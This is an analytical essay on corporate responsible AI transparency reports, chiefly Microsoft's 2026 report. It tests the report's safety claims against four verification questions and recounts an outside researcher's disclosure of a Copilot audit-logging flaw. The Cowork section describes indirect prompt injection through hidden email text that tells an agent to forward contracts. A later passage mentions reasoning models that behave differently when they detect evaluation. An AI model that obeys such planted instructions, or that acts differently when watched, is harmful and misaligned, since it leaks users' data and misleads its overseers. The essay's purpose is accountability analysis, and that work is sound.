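# Corporate responsible AI transparency reports: what they contain and whether outsiders can check their safety claims

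## What these reports are and what checking one would involve

A responsible AI transparency report is a company's periodic public account of how it governs artificial intelligence across its products. It covers who approves a launch, how staff test a system beforehand, and what the company does when a system fails. Microsoft publishes such a report every year under that name, and Google calls its own a progress report. The company writes the report about itself and mostly decides what goes in. Readers can usually learn how much safety work the company did, but it is much harder to learn how well that work succeeded or who outside the company could find out.

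### Documents with similar names

A model card or system card describes what one model or product does, how the developer tested it, and what its limits are. A frontier safety framework contains a company's published rules for deciding when a highly capable model is too dangerous to train or release without further safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI itself. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* traces the company's framework to commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other organisations made in May 2024. OpenAI wrote at the time that these included a pledge to publish safety frameworks. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much severe risk its models pose.

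Readers can look in a chatbot's system card for how it did on a test of bioweapons knowledge, in the frontier safety framework for the result that would have delayed its release, and in the risk report for the developer's case that the remaining danger is small. The company-wide transparency report also has to cover products such as the translation app and the office assistant, so it has less room for each one.

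Long before they reported on AI, technology companies published "transparency reports" about government requests. Google began in 2010 to report the requests it received from governments to remove content or hand over information. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) says that Google counted more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions that year. Brazil sent 398, asking for the removal of over 19,000 items, and Google complied with 68 of them. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and more than 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

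Microsoft had these older reports in mind when it promised one on AI, and argued that they had made companies more accountable. The analogy is imperfect because a government that sends a request can keep its own record of it, while an internal safety review leaves records only inside the company. Bommasani and colleagues note that even with the older reports, companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the figures.

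### From Google's first update to Microsoft's first report

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) was meant only to point practitioners to technical work and give everyone else a sense of how much the company was doing. Much of it therefore consists of counts: more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning, researchers had published 79 papers, and the company had reviewed "hundreds" of AI-related projects. The descriptions of three of those reviews are more informative. In one, Google allowed researchers to publish a paper on synthetic speech but decided not to release code for building voice models from arbitrary recordings.

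In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the promises listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included public reporting. The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, calls for a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Such a report is essentially a system card, and the text does not require a company to publish an annual report on itself. The pledge also applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company whose models trailed the leaders' did not have to publish one. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model instead.

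The Associated Press pointed out the same day that some of the companies' commitments called for outside oversight but did not detail who would audit the technology or hold anyone accountable. PBS ran the story as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

The annual report was Microsoft's own addition. Microsoft (2023) promised, in a separate list of commitments that week, to inform the public every year about its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in managing AI responsibly and safely. Performance is harder to report on than policies, since a company can describe its policies without knowing whether they work. Microsoft kept the promise in May 2024 with its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). In the foreword, the company's president and its chief responsible AI officer (Smith and Crampton, in *Providing further transparency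 on our responsible AI efforts*) called the pledge a step beyond the White House commitments and invited the public, other organisations and governments to use the report.

Those readers want different things. Customers read partly to learn from the company's experience. Hutson and Crampton (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that customers and partners were eager to learn how Microsoft had scaled up its programme. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system may also need something to show its own supervisors. A regulator wants to know whether the company follows the rules that apply to it and where to look if it doesn't, and an investor wants to know how exposed the company is to lawsuits, fines and withdrawn products. Researchers probably have the hardest time. They need methods and figures that they can reuse and compare across companies, so they can do very little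 with a well-told account of good governance, though it may be enough for a customer. Bommasani and colleagues found that social media platforms each measured things in their own way, which made comparison difficult.

### Govern, map, measure, manage

Microsoft organizes its reports around the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out its four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities, training and culture, and applies across the other three. "Map" means working out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, in enough detail for a first decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" means testing for those risks before launch and regularly afterwards. "Manage" means deciding what to do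 about them, which can include not deploying the system, and planning for incidents.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot. Mapping identifies the risk that it will state a wrong dose. Measuring finds how often it does so over a few thousand realistic questions. Managing might mean sending every question about doses to a pharmacist, and governing includes deciding who has the authority to cancel the launch.

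Microsoft used these words as headings in 2024 and 2025, and again in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). But a chapter headed "Measure" does not have to contain any measurements. NIST's framework calls for documented test results and reviewers who did not build the system, but those reviewers may be company employees. The framework is also voluntary, so it can't require anyone to publish what they documented.

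### Four kinds of claim

Most of the statements that a reader might want to check are of four kinds. The examples here are invented.

- **Activity count**, a figure for work done: "Our staff completed 12,000 hours of safety training."
- **Description of process**, an account of how the company makes decisions: "A review board must approve every high-risk product before launch."
- **Outcome measure**, a figure for what the work achieved: "The board stopped 9 of the 140 launches it reviewed."
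- **Overall judgement**: "The assistant is safe to release."

Real reports move between these. Microsoft opened its 2024 report with counts, including 30 responsible AI tools for customers and a training module that 99 percent of employees had completed. It later describes how it releases an application to a small group first and widens access in phases, and concludes that "we can be confident the application is behaving in the intended way". The passage supports this overall judgement with a description of process but no outcome measure. Phased release may well be a good idea, but to check that judgement a reader would need to know what Microsoft found in the early phases and how often it held an application back as a result.

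Outcome measures can mislead too. Nine stopped launches out of 140 might reflect a strict board or a bad year for proposals, and a company could raise the number by sending the board proposals it expects to be rejected. The figure is still evidence about whether the board has any effect, unlike the training hours or the rule about approval. An overall judgement such as "safe to release" depends on a threshold, so it means little until the company has stated how much harm it would accept, and to whom.

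### Four questions, and one claim that passes them

Verification means testing whether a claim is true with evidence that the claimant does not alone control. Four questions establish how far it has gone:

1. Is the claim precise enough to be false?
2. Is the evidence public?
3. Can an outsider repeat the test?
4. Has an independent party with inside access confirmed it?

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its practices. An audit is a narrower kind of check, in which an outside party with access to non-public information judges against a stated standard. For example, a university lab that attacks a public chatbot is a third-party evaluator, but it isn't conducting an audit.

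Suppose a company reports that "we ran 100 red-team exercises". Red teaming means attacking one's own system on purpose to find out how it fails. The claim is precise enough to be false, as it would be if the team ran only 60. The company should also define "exercise", which could mean a month's work by ten specialists or an afternoon's work by two interns. The evidence is the team's logs, and the company might publish a dated list of the exercises that includes the attacks used. An outsider could then try those attacks on the public product, but this would not repeat the exercises exactly, because the red team probably worked on an earlier version with different safeguards. An auditor could count the exercises in the complete logs.

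Suppose an auditor confirms that all 100 exercises took place. The reader still can't tell whether the product is safe, because three very different companies could truthfully make the same claim. One found 40 serious flaws and fixed them all before launch. Another found the same 40 and launched without fixing them. At the third, the testers found nothing because they kept trying the same few tricks.

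The missing information is how many serious flaws the team found, what share of them the engineers fixed, and how often the same attacks succeed afterwards. A count of red-teaming exercises can't supply these figures. Microsoft's 2024 report draws a related distinction between red teaming, which is meant to find risks, and systematic measurement, which is meant to estimate how common they are and how well the safeguards work.

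Even a rate needs careful reading. If a tester draws 100 prompts at random from ordinary use and none produces a harmful reply, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, because at that rate 100 prompts would produce no harmful replies roughly one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.048). At 3 percent, a service that gives a million replies a day would give 30,000 harmful ones. Red-team attacks are not drawn at random from ordinary use, so finding no failures in them doesn't support even this loose bound. In the July 2023 commitments, the companies recognised that systems may still have weaknesses after robust red teaming.

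### What a company may reasonably withhold

A company may have a good reason not to publish the evidence for a claim. A full record of a successful attack, for example, shows others how to repeat it. The White House commitments therefore ask companies to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that doing so is responsible. In its 2023 promises, Microsoft ruled out releasing details of vulnerabilities that could put customers, suppliers, partners or competitors in imminent danger, and offered to share red-team results on its most capable models in summary form.

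Privacy is another reason. The best evidence of how a chatbot fails is often a user's conversation with it, which may be about an illness or a divorce. Companies had the same problem with the older transparency reports and, as Bommasani and colleagues explain, generally published aggregate figures. Trade secrets are also a reason. The companies at the White House agreed to treat the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone could use to run a copy) as core intellectual property. The September version of the commitments also made red teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and to companies' contracts.

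These reasons justify less secrecy than they might seem to. Publishing an attack that still works is dangerous, but it's hard to see how anyone could misuse the number of launches a review board stopped. A company can describe a flaw after fixing it, and it can publish the rate of harmful replies without publishing the conversations. If the evidence must stay confidential, the company can let an independent party examine it, so claims can be verified without making the evidence public.

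A figure may also be missing because the company never collected it, which is a different failing, so a gap alone doesn't prove concealment. It is still some reason for suspicion, because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, companies that choose the contents of their own reports can report only where the facts favor them.

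## Microsoft's 2026 report: what it counts and what it leaves out

Microsoft published its third Responsible AI Transparency Report on 1 September 2026. It has 69 pages, 103 endnotes and five parts. The first part describes five trends, including the spread of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps using other software. The second explains how the company develops, releases and monitors its products. The third covers how Microsoft itself uses AI, and the fourth covers its work with researchers, standards bodies, customers and local communities. The fifth part is short and sets out the company's plans.

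The second part, which is 22 pages long, contains almost everything relevant to whether the products are safe. The fourth part covers a much wider range of topics, including Minecraft lessons about AI and a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington. This material is reasonable to include because communities and customers also read the report, but a reader who wants test results can skip much of it.

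### The new Standard and the route to release

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook. The company wrote it in 2019 and, according to its 2025 report, publicly released a revised version in 2022. It rewrote the Standard again over the past year. A Developer Chapter now covers AI that Microsoft builds, and a new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft provides to its staff or customers. The rules for developers differ between models, platforms on which customers build their own AI, and finished applications.

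Microsoft also split the rules into core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements, which apply only in cases such as agents or highly capable models. This lets the company add a rule for one kind of product without revising the others. One new set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that remember users and discuss personal matters with them. It requires product teams to keep the chatbot from behaving too much like a person and to set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

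More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the rewrite, and Microsoft compared the result with more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The report describes this consultation but omits most of the new Standard's requirements, and none of the endnotes links to the Standard's text. Microsoft says that teams must reduce risks to "an acceptable level" but gives no example of such a level for any product.

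Suppose a Microsoft team wants to release an assistant that helps hospitals decide which patients to see first. The team answers a short set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign a risk level and a list of requirements. The team then works out what could go wrong, tests for it and adds safeguards. For high-impact products, central teams also run tests, including the AI Red Team, which Microsoft described in 2025 as independent of the product teams. Experts from outside the product team review the work before release. Microsoft often releases a product to a small group first, and it keeps monitoring the product afterwards.

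Those first answers determine how much scrutiny the product gets. Microsoft says it has added quality control at this step, but it doesn't say how often the checkers move a product to a higher risk level. It also doesn't say who makes the final decision if the reviewers object and the product team wants to go ahead.

### Sensitive Uses

The hospital assistant would need a second review as well, under a programme called Sensitive Uses. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs it for products whose foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

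- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory could;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras with computer vision could if they discouraged people from assembling in public.

Microsoft permits sensitive uses, but the team must notify the Office of Responsible AI and take extra steps. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire for AI companies, Microsoft distinguishes sensitive uses from restricted uses, on which it places specific limits, and from unsupported uses, for which it did not design or test the system. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that reviews of sensitive uses often lead to requirements beyond the usual ones. These extra requirements are the programme's main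 product, so it would be useful to know how many cases led to them.

The programme has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, and over 450 of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft says that more than 30 percent of these recent submissions involved agents or other kinds of autonomy, and that nearly 30 percent were custom systems for particular customers. Of the custom systems, nearly 21 percent were in healthcare and life sciences and 10 percent in financial services. That works out to fewer than 30 health cases and about 13 financial ones.

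The three triggers don't quite explain this caseload. Microsoft writes that its office agent, Copilot Cowork, qualified for review "because of Cowork's agentic capabilities", but being an agent is not one of the triggers. Perhaps the reviewers thought that an agent with access to someone's email could injure people or affect their opportunities. Or perhaps the programme, whose full name also includes "Emerging Technologies", reviews any sufficiently new technology. That policy would be more cautious than the published one, but outsiders would need to know which policy applies to check whether Microsoft had reviewed everything it should have.

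### The figures, and which of them can be compared

Some of the main figures cover July to June, and others cover the calendar year 2025. The earlier figures in this table come from Microsoft's 2025 report.

| Figure in the 2026 report | Period | Earlier figure | Fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 1,300 cases in 2024 | Only roughly |
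| More than 450 Sensitive Uses cases | July 2025 to June 2026 | A percentage breakdown for 2024, without a total | No |
| More than 100 red-team operations | 2025 | 67 in 2024 | Yes, if "operation" means the same |
| 99 percent of employees completed the conduct course | Latest edition, no date | 99 percent by 22 January 2025 | Yes |
| Ten outside firms with general testing expertise | "Over the last year" | None | No |
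| Eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe risks | "Over the last year" | None | No |
| Nine AI systems certified under ISO 42001 | At publication | Two in early 2025 | Yes |

The red-team numbers give the clearest year-to-year comparison of any of the activity counts. Both cover a calendar year and the same team, and they are consistent with Microsoft's statement that testing increased 1.5 times. But Microsoft doesn't say what counts as an operation or how many flaws the team found in either year.

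The comparison of reviews is weaker, though it looks more impressive. Microsoft describes both figures in nearly the same words (cases "submitted to receive guidance from experts"), and each covers twelve months. At face value, the caseload grew by about 90 percent. But neither figure covers January to June 2025, so the growth took place over eighteen months rather than twelve. Microsoft also changed its rules for sorting products by risk in the meantime, which may have changed what gets counted as a case.

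Even a consistent count of reviews wouldn't show how thorough they are. At nearly 2,500 a year, Microsoft completes about ten every working day. Some probably cover minor updates to existing products and take little time. In 2024, Microsoft said its responsible AI team had grown from 350 to more than 400 people in half a year, according to *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (Nguyen, 2024). The 2026 report doesn't give the team's size, so readers can't tell whether the number of reviewers kept up with the number of reviews.

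The 99 percent figure is the same as in 2024 and 2025 and can hardly rise. It refers to completion of Trust Code, a general business conduct course that includes responsible AI as one of its topics. The course teaches employees that the rules exist, which is useful, but a product team needs to know much more. Microsoft also runs more specialised training, such as workshops on how attackers might exploit agents, which more than 3,000 engineers attended.

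Microsoft no longer reports some of the figures it gave in earlier years. It counted 33 Transparency Notes, which explain the abilities and limits of its platform services, in its first report and a total of 40 in its 2025 report. In 2026 it counts 20 "application and platform cards" published since January, a different kind of document under a new template. The share of Sensitive Uses cases that involve generative AI was nearly 70 percent in 2023, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and 77 percent in 2024. Microsoft now reports the share that involves agents instead. There are good reasons for such changes, since almost every case may now involve generative AI, but after three annual reports a reader can follow very few numbers from one year to the next.

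### One number with three descriptions

Microsoft describes the figure of nearly 2,500 in several ways. In the key takeaways, it is the number of "product and feature reviews" that Microsoft supported. In a later summary table, Microsoft writes that it "assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases". In the detailed passage on release, the figure is the number of cases that employees "submitted" for guidance.

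A submitted case may still be waiting for a decision, or the team may have dropped the product. Experts have looked at a reviewed case, but they may have rejected it. A released product has presumably shipped. If Microsoft had counted each stage separately, readers could have used the gap between reviews and releases to estimate how many products the process stopped or delayed. Microsoft instead uses one number for submissions, reviews and releases, so either every submission passed or, more likely, it used the words loosely.

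The share related to agents has a similar problem. In the summary table, Microsoft says that 30 percent of the 2,500 releases were related to agents, which would be about 750. In two other places, it says that more than 30 percent of the 450 Sensitive Uses cases were, which would be about 135. Both statements could be true by coincidence, but the detailed section on release supports only the smaller figure, so the larger one may well be a mistake. The Sensitive Uses figure is safer to cite.

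There is also a minor discrepancy in the training figures. Microsoft's programmes reached "more than 20,000" engineers, policymakers and customers according to the report, but "nearly 20,000" according to the Microsoft web page that summarises it. An auditor would probably have caught all three discrepancies, which suggests that nobody outside Microsoft checked the numbers before publication.

### Looking for results

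Microsoft can report precise figures for outcomes, and its 2026 report gives several. It says that Microsoft's human resources staff handled 20 percent more cases with Copilot's help, that developers using GitHub Copilot finished certain coding tasks 55 percent faster, and that the plant in Quincy cut the use of drinking water there by an average of 97 percent. None of these figures concerns the safety of an AI product.

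For safety, the following are absent from the whole report, endnotes included:

- the number of releases that reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for changes;
- the number of Sensitive Uses cases that ended in a refusal or in extra requirements;
- a failure rate for any named product, with or without its safeguards;
- the number of flaws the AI Red Team found, how serious they were, and how many the engineers fixed before launch;
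- any finding by the outside firms and government institutes that tested Microsoft's models.

Microsoft gives a breakdown by type of the security and safety cases that people reported to it in 2025. This shows what people report, but calculating a failure rate would require a count of how often the products were used.

The case studies describe changes to products in words rather than numbers. The developers of an image model made a child-safety filter stricter, and the team behind Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, designed it to ask users for missing details such as how long a symptom has lasted. So the process has some effect on products, at least in the cases Microsoft chose to describe. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged Copilot Health's answers for clarity, helpfulness and safety, but Microsoft doesn't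 report their scores.

Microsoft should publish failure rates together with the method used to measure them and that method's weaknesses, as scientists do. A rate on its own could mislead, particularly if readers compared it with another company's. Microsoft's own researchers have found serious problems with common red-teaming metrics and with tests in which one AI system grades another, and they warn that both can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. These problems are a reasonable argument for leaving rates out, but describing a rate only as "low" doesn't avoid them, because the description rests on the same measurements.

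The company has published such rates before. Microsoft's 2025 report describes a test of whether Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, would guess sensitive facts about people from their voices, such as their personality or country of origin. The model did so in 27 percent of test prompts. After the team added an instruction not to make such guesses, the figure fell to 0.4 percent, which gives developers who build on the model a good reason to keep the instruction. The report doesn't give the number of prompts, but it does give a starting rate, a change and a result, which the 2026 case studies lack.

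Microsoft also reported that year that repeated rounds of testing and retraining had cut harmful content from its Phi-3 models by an average of 75 percent. This figure is less useful because it doesn't show how much harmful content remained. The rate could have fallen from 40 percent to 10 percent or from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent, and most people would call the model safe only in the second case.

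### MAI-Image-2 and the missing number

MAI-Image-2 is a Microsoft model that turns written descriptions into pictures. It came out in spring 2026, and people can use it through Bing Image Creator or build it into their own products. Work on its safeguards began with its predecessor, MAI-Image-1, so the case study covers both models.

The team first removed violent images and child abuse imagery from the training data. It then tested MAI-Image-1 with all external filters switched off and found that the model could produce harmful pictures, especially when testers disguised their requests. Next, the team added filters for prompts and finished images, tested the model against Microsoft's own collection of hostile prompts and on a public benchmarking platform, and reviewed child safety. The review showed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" may produce a picture of children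 even though the user didn't ask for any. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

Microsoft explains its method well here, but at almost every step it describes the size of a result without giving a number. The unfiltered model produced "a limited set" of harmful outputs, the filters showed "strong baseline performance", and "a small subset" of images needed a closer look.

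The report comes closest to a real measurement in its account of MAI-Image-2. Reviewers manually checked more than 2,000 generated images and identified "only a very small number" as potentially harmful. Microsoft says these were ambiguous rather than clearly unsafe, and gives the example of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. It concluded that the risk was low.

The calculation that gave about 3 percent for 100 harmless replies also works for larger samples. If *p* is the true rate of harmful images, and the images are independent of one another, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing none in *n* images is the one at which the chance of that result falls to 5 percent:

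(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 2,000 images, the result is 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. So if reviewers found no clearly unsafe images, which is how Microsoft's account reads, the true rate could still be as high as 1,500 per million, the 95 percent upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but a sample of this size can't show that.

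For the images that reviewers did flag as potentially harmful, everything depends on the count that Microsoft left out:

| Images flagged out of 2,000 | Observed rate per million | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,500 | about 3,900 |
| 10 | 5,000 | about 8,500 |
| 20 | 10,000 | about 14,500 |

A writer could call 3 "a very small number", and probably 20 too, since 20 is only 1 percent of the sample. Yet the observed rates differ almost sevenfold. A company that wanted to use the model in an app for schools might accept one rate and reject the other, and it can't tell from the report which rate the model has.

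The bound also holds only for prompts like those in the test, and Microsoft says only that the images came from "private benchmarking". If the prompts were ordinary, the result is weak evidence of how well the filters stop people who try to get around them. Ordinary users probably see fewer bad images than the table suggests if the prompts were hostile. If the test used several images from the same prompt, those images would also resemble one another, so 2,000 of them would contain less information than 2,000 independent images and the true bound would be higher.

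The same arithmetic applies to the most reassuring statement in the case study, that the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts testers made. It has good reason to keep the prompts secret, but no good reason to withhold the number. If testers made 30 attempts and the system blocked every one, it could still miss nearly 10 percent of such attempts. With 3,000 attempts, that figure would fall to about 0.1 percent.

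### Copilot Cowork and the missing baseline

Copilot Cowork works inside Microsoft's office software. Users make requests in ordinary language, and it can send emails with attachments, schedule meetings and manage a calendar. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only displays its answers, Cowork may have already emailed a mistake to a customer by the time the user sees it.

The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified several risks. The most distinctive is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an attacker might send the user an email that includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest contracts. The user can't see the instruction, but the agent reads it and may follow it.

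The developers tested Cowork against such attacks, against direct attempts by users to defeat its safeguards, and for harmful or inaccurate output. Microsoft reports the outcome in one sentence: the results "showed a higher degree of resistance across these risk areas while maintaining performance". Microsoft does not say what the baseline was. It could be an earlier version of Cowork, the same version before the team added safeguards, or another product.

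Even with a named baseline, the sentence would have to include numbers. Resistance goes up whether the share of attacks that succeed falls from 40 percent to 20 percent or from 2 percent to 1 percent. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who sends five emails has about a 67 percent chance of at least one success at the 20 percent rate (1 − 0.8⁵), and about a 5 percent chance at the 1 percent rate.

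The safeguards are easier to assess because Microsoft describes them in some detail. Cowork can access only what the user can already access, though this limit helps less when the user can open nearly everything, as a finance director might. Cowork also warns the user when it detects a possible prompt injection and asks for approval before certain actions. According to an endnote, Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and designs its systems to limit the damage.

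Microsoft's report is unclear about when Cowork needs approval. Microsoft says in one passage that Cowork requires approval for "sensitive actions" and in another for "certain actions". In the fullest version, every action that sends or changes content needs approval unless the user "already" gave permission in the initial instructions. That exception is understandable, since approving every email would be tiresome. But suppose a user writes "answer today's supplier emails for me", and one of those emails contains a hidden instruction to attach the company's price list. The user has already given permission to send replies. Microsoft doesn't explain how broadly Cowork interprets that permission, so readers can't tell whether it would ask before attaching the list.

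Microsoft released Cowork to early users in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Microsoft says the phased release let the team find real-world problems and confirm that the safeguards worked. The case study doesn't mention any problems from those months. Either there were none, which would be surprising for a new kind of agent and worth reporting, or Microsoft chose to leave them out.

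Microsoft's researchers also report that language models built for step-by-step reasoning behave differently when they detect that someone is evaluating them, which suggests caution about any test of this kind. If the model behind Cowork does the same, its performance in the laboratory may not match its performance in an office. Evidence from the early release could have helped show whether the two match.

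### What the report is good for

The report still has some value. Smith and Crampton wrote that the first one would let Microsoft record its practices, set goals and hold itself accountable. A company that has described its rules in public finds it harder to abandon them quietly. If Microsoft released a patient-ranking system without a Sensitive Uses review, an employee or a journalist could point to the published triggers for that review.

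The report also helps customers ask better questions. A bank considering Cowork learns that hidden instructions are a known danger and that there is an approval rule with an exception. It can then demand the test results under a confidentiality agreement, or run its own tests before giving the agent access to client files. Large customers can often get information this way that Microsoft would not publish.

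Other firms probably gain the most from the report. A smaller company can follow the steps in the image case study without repeating all of Microsoft's mistakes, and it can use some of the same tools. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post that announced the report, describes RAMPART, which turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can rerun after every change. Microsoft also helped compile a public collection of more than 200,000 prompts from a contest in which over 800 participants attacked a simulated email assistant.

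The missing results are most frustrating here because Microsoft has helped to build much of what an outsider would need to check its claims. Microsoft says in the report that ASSERT, another of its free tools, keeps versions of its test data and scoring methods so that auditors or other outsiders can repeat an evaluation, but it doesn't publish an ASSERT evaluation of Cowork. In the blog post, Microsoft argues that "we cannot meaningfully assess progress if every organization measures AI risks differently", and it supports AILuminate, a set of shared safety tests from the engineering consortium MLCommons. The report mentions AILuminate repeatedly but gives no score for any Microsoft product. Microsoft could go a long way towards answering the objections above by using these tools and tests on its own products in public.

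### The main claims and the four questions

The table applies the four questions to the report's main claims, and to one minor claim that does better than most of them.

| Claim | Precise enough to be false? | Evidence public? | Can an outsider repeat the test? | Independent confirmation from inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews | Partly: the meaning of "review" shifts | No | No | None reported |
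| More than 100 red-team operations | Yes, once Microsoft defines "operation" | No | No | None reported |
| MAI-Image-2 poses a low risk | No: "low" has no threshold | No | Partly, with new prompts on the public product | None reported |
| Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" | No: no baseline | No | Partly, with new attacks | None reported |
| Cowork refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance | Yes | No | Yes, any customer can try | None reported |
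| Nine AI systems have ISO 42001 certification | Yes | Partly: the systems, but no audit findings | No | Yes, of the management process |

The claim about evaluating employees takes up only half a sentence in the Cowork case study, but it is one of the easiest in the report to check because it concerns the product's behavior in a situation any customer can create. A manager could ask Cowork in twenty different ways to rate a member of staff and know within an hour whether the claim held up. Microsoft could make many more claims of this kind without revealing anything dangerous.

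The two most important safety claims, about MAI-Image-2 and Cowork, do worst on the first question. This is a bigger problem than the lack of public evidence, because even an auditor with full access to Microsoft's files could not confirm the claims as written.

Only the certification is independently confirmed. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and Microsoft helped to write it. In 2025 Microsoft said that certification of its office assistant meant an independent third party had validated the company's framework for managing risks. This counts as an audit, and the increase from two certified systems to nine is some of the more solid progress in the 2026 report. But the auditors judged a management process, so a company could in principle pass and still sell an agent that obeys one hidden instruction in ten, if it had identified and documented the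 risk and followed its own procedure in deciding to accept it.

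## A Copilot logging flaw, as told by Microsoft and by outside researchers

Most of the safety claims in Microsoft's 2026 report concern events that nobody outside the company saw. One exception is a paragraph on incidents, which describes a "novel" issue that let Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, open a customer's files without leaving the usual record. A year earlier, an outside researcher published a longer and much angrier account of what is almost certainly the same flaw.

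### What an audit log is for, and how this one failed

An audit log records who did what in a computer system, and when. Microsoft's office suite, Microsoft 365, has a central log called the Unified Audit Log, and Microsoft automatically adds Copilot activity to it for any customer that turns auditing on. Most entries matter only when something has gone wrong, such as when a salesperson leaves for a competitor and the employer wants to know which client lists that person opened in the last week.

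Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio explained the flaw in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Normally, when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log shows that Copilot opened it. But if the employee also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still gave the summary and the file was missing from the log. Korman calls the log "empty", while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. With such an entry, an investigator would know that the employee had used Copilot, and when, but not which file it had summarised.

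Neither Korman nor Microsoft explains the cause. The pattern suggests that the log recorded the files Copilot cited rather than the files it opened, but that is a guess.

The flaw removed the evidence that someone had used Copilot to read a file, which would mainly help a dishonest employee or an intruder who had taken over an employee's account. It didn't give them access to new files, because Copilot can open only what the signed-in user can already open. The gaps in the log could also appear by accident. Korman noticed them while testing a Pistachio feature that used the log, and honest employees had probably caused the same gaps without knowing it.

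### Six weeks in the summer of 2025

Korman found the problem on 4 July 2025 and immediately reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), the team that handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products. Three days later MSRC marked the report as "reproducing", meaning its engineers were trying to trigger the flaw themselves. On 10 July Korman went to collect more evidence and found that Copilot's behaviour had already changed. Microsoft told him on 2 August that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

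Korman then asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that security teams follow to learn about flaws in the products they use. MSRC answered that it issues these numbers when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach everyone automatically. That contradicted the policy Microsoft had published in MSRC's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act.

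When Korman pointed this out, MSRC replied, "I understand you may not have full visibility into how MSRC approaches these cases". It added that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", so the promise didn't apply. Korman hadn't known that the flaw had a rating. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

Korman concedes that the second explanation fits Microsoft's policy, but he objects to the policy itself, with good reason. The CVE programme's rules say that a company should publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm *or* if it requires action or a risk assessment by somebody else. MSRC emphasised the "or" in its 2024 post. A hospital with six weeks of unreliable logs has a risk to assess even if it has no update to install. MSRC also recognised in 2024 that some customers wouldn't want to spend time on flaws that required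 nothing of them, so it added a filter to hide those entries. The number of notices is therefore a weak reason not to publish.

Microsoft handled two other Copilot flaws more openly. In June 2025 it told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed a flaw called EchoLeak before any customers were affected, and it thanked the researchers. Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* describes a critical flaw that did get a CVE number in 2026, even though customers didn't need to take any action. Attackers could have used either flaw to steal data. The logging flaw was less dangerous in that sense, but it left customers with a false record, and a silent fix does not correct the old entries.

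### An earlier warning

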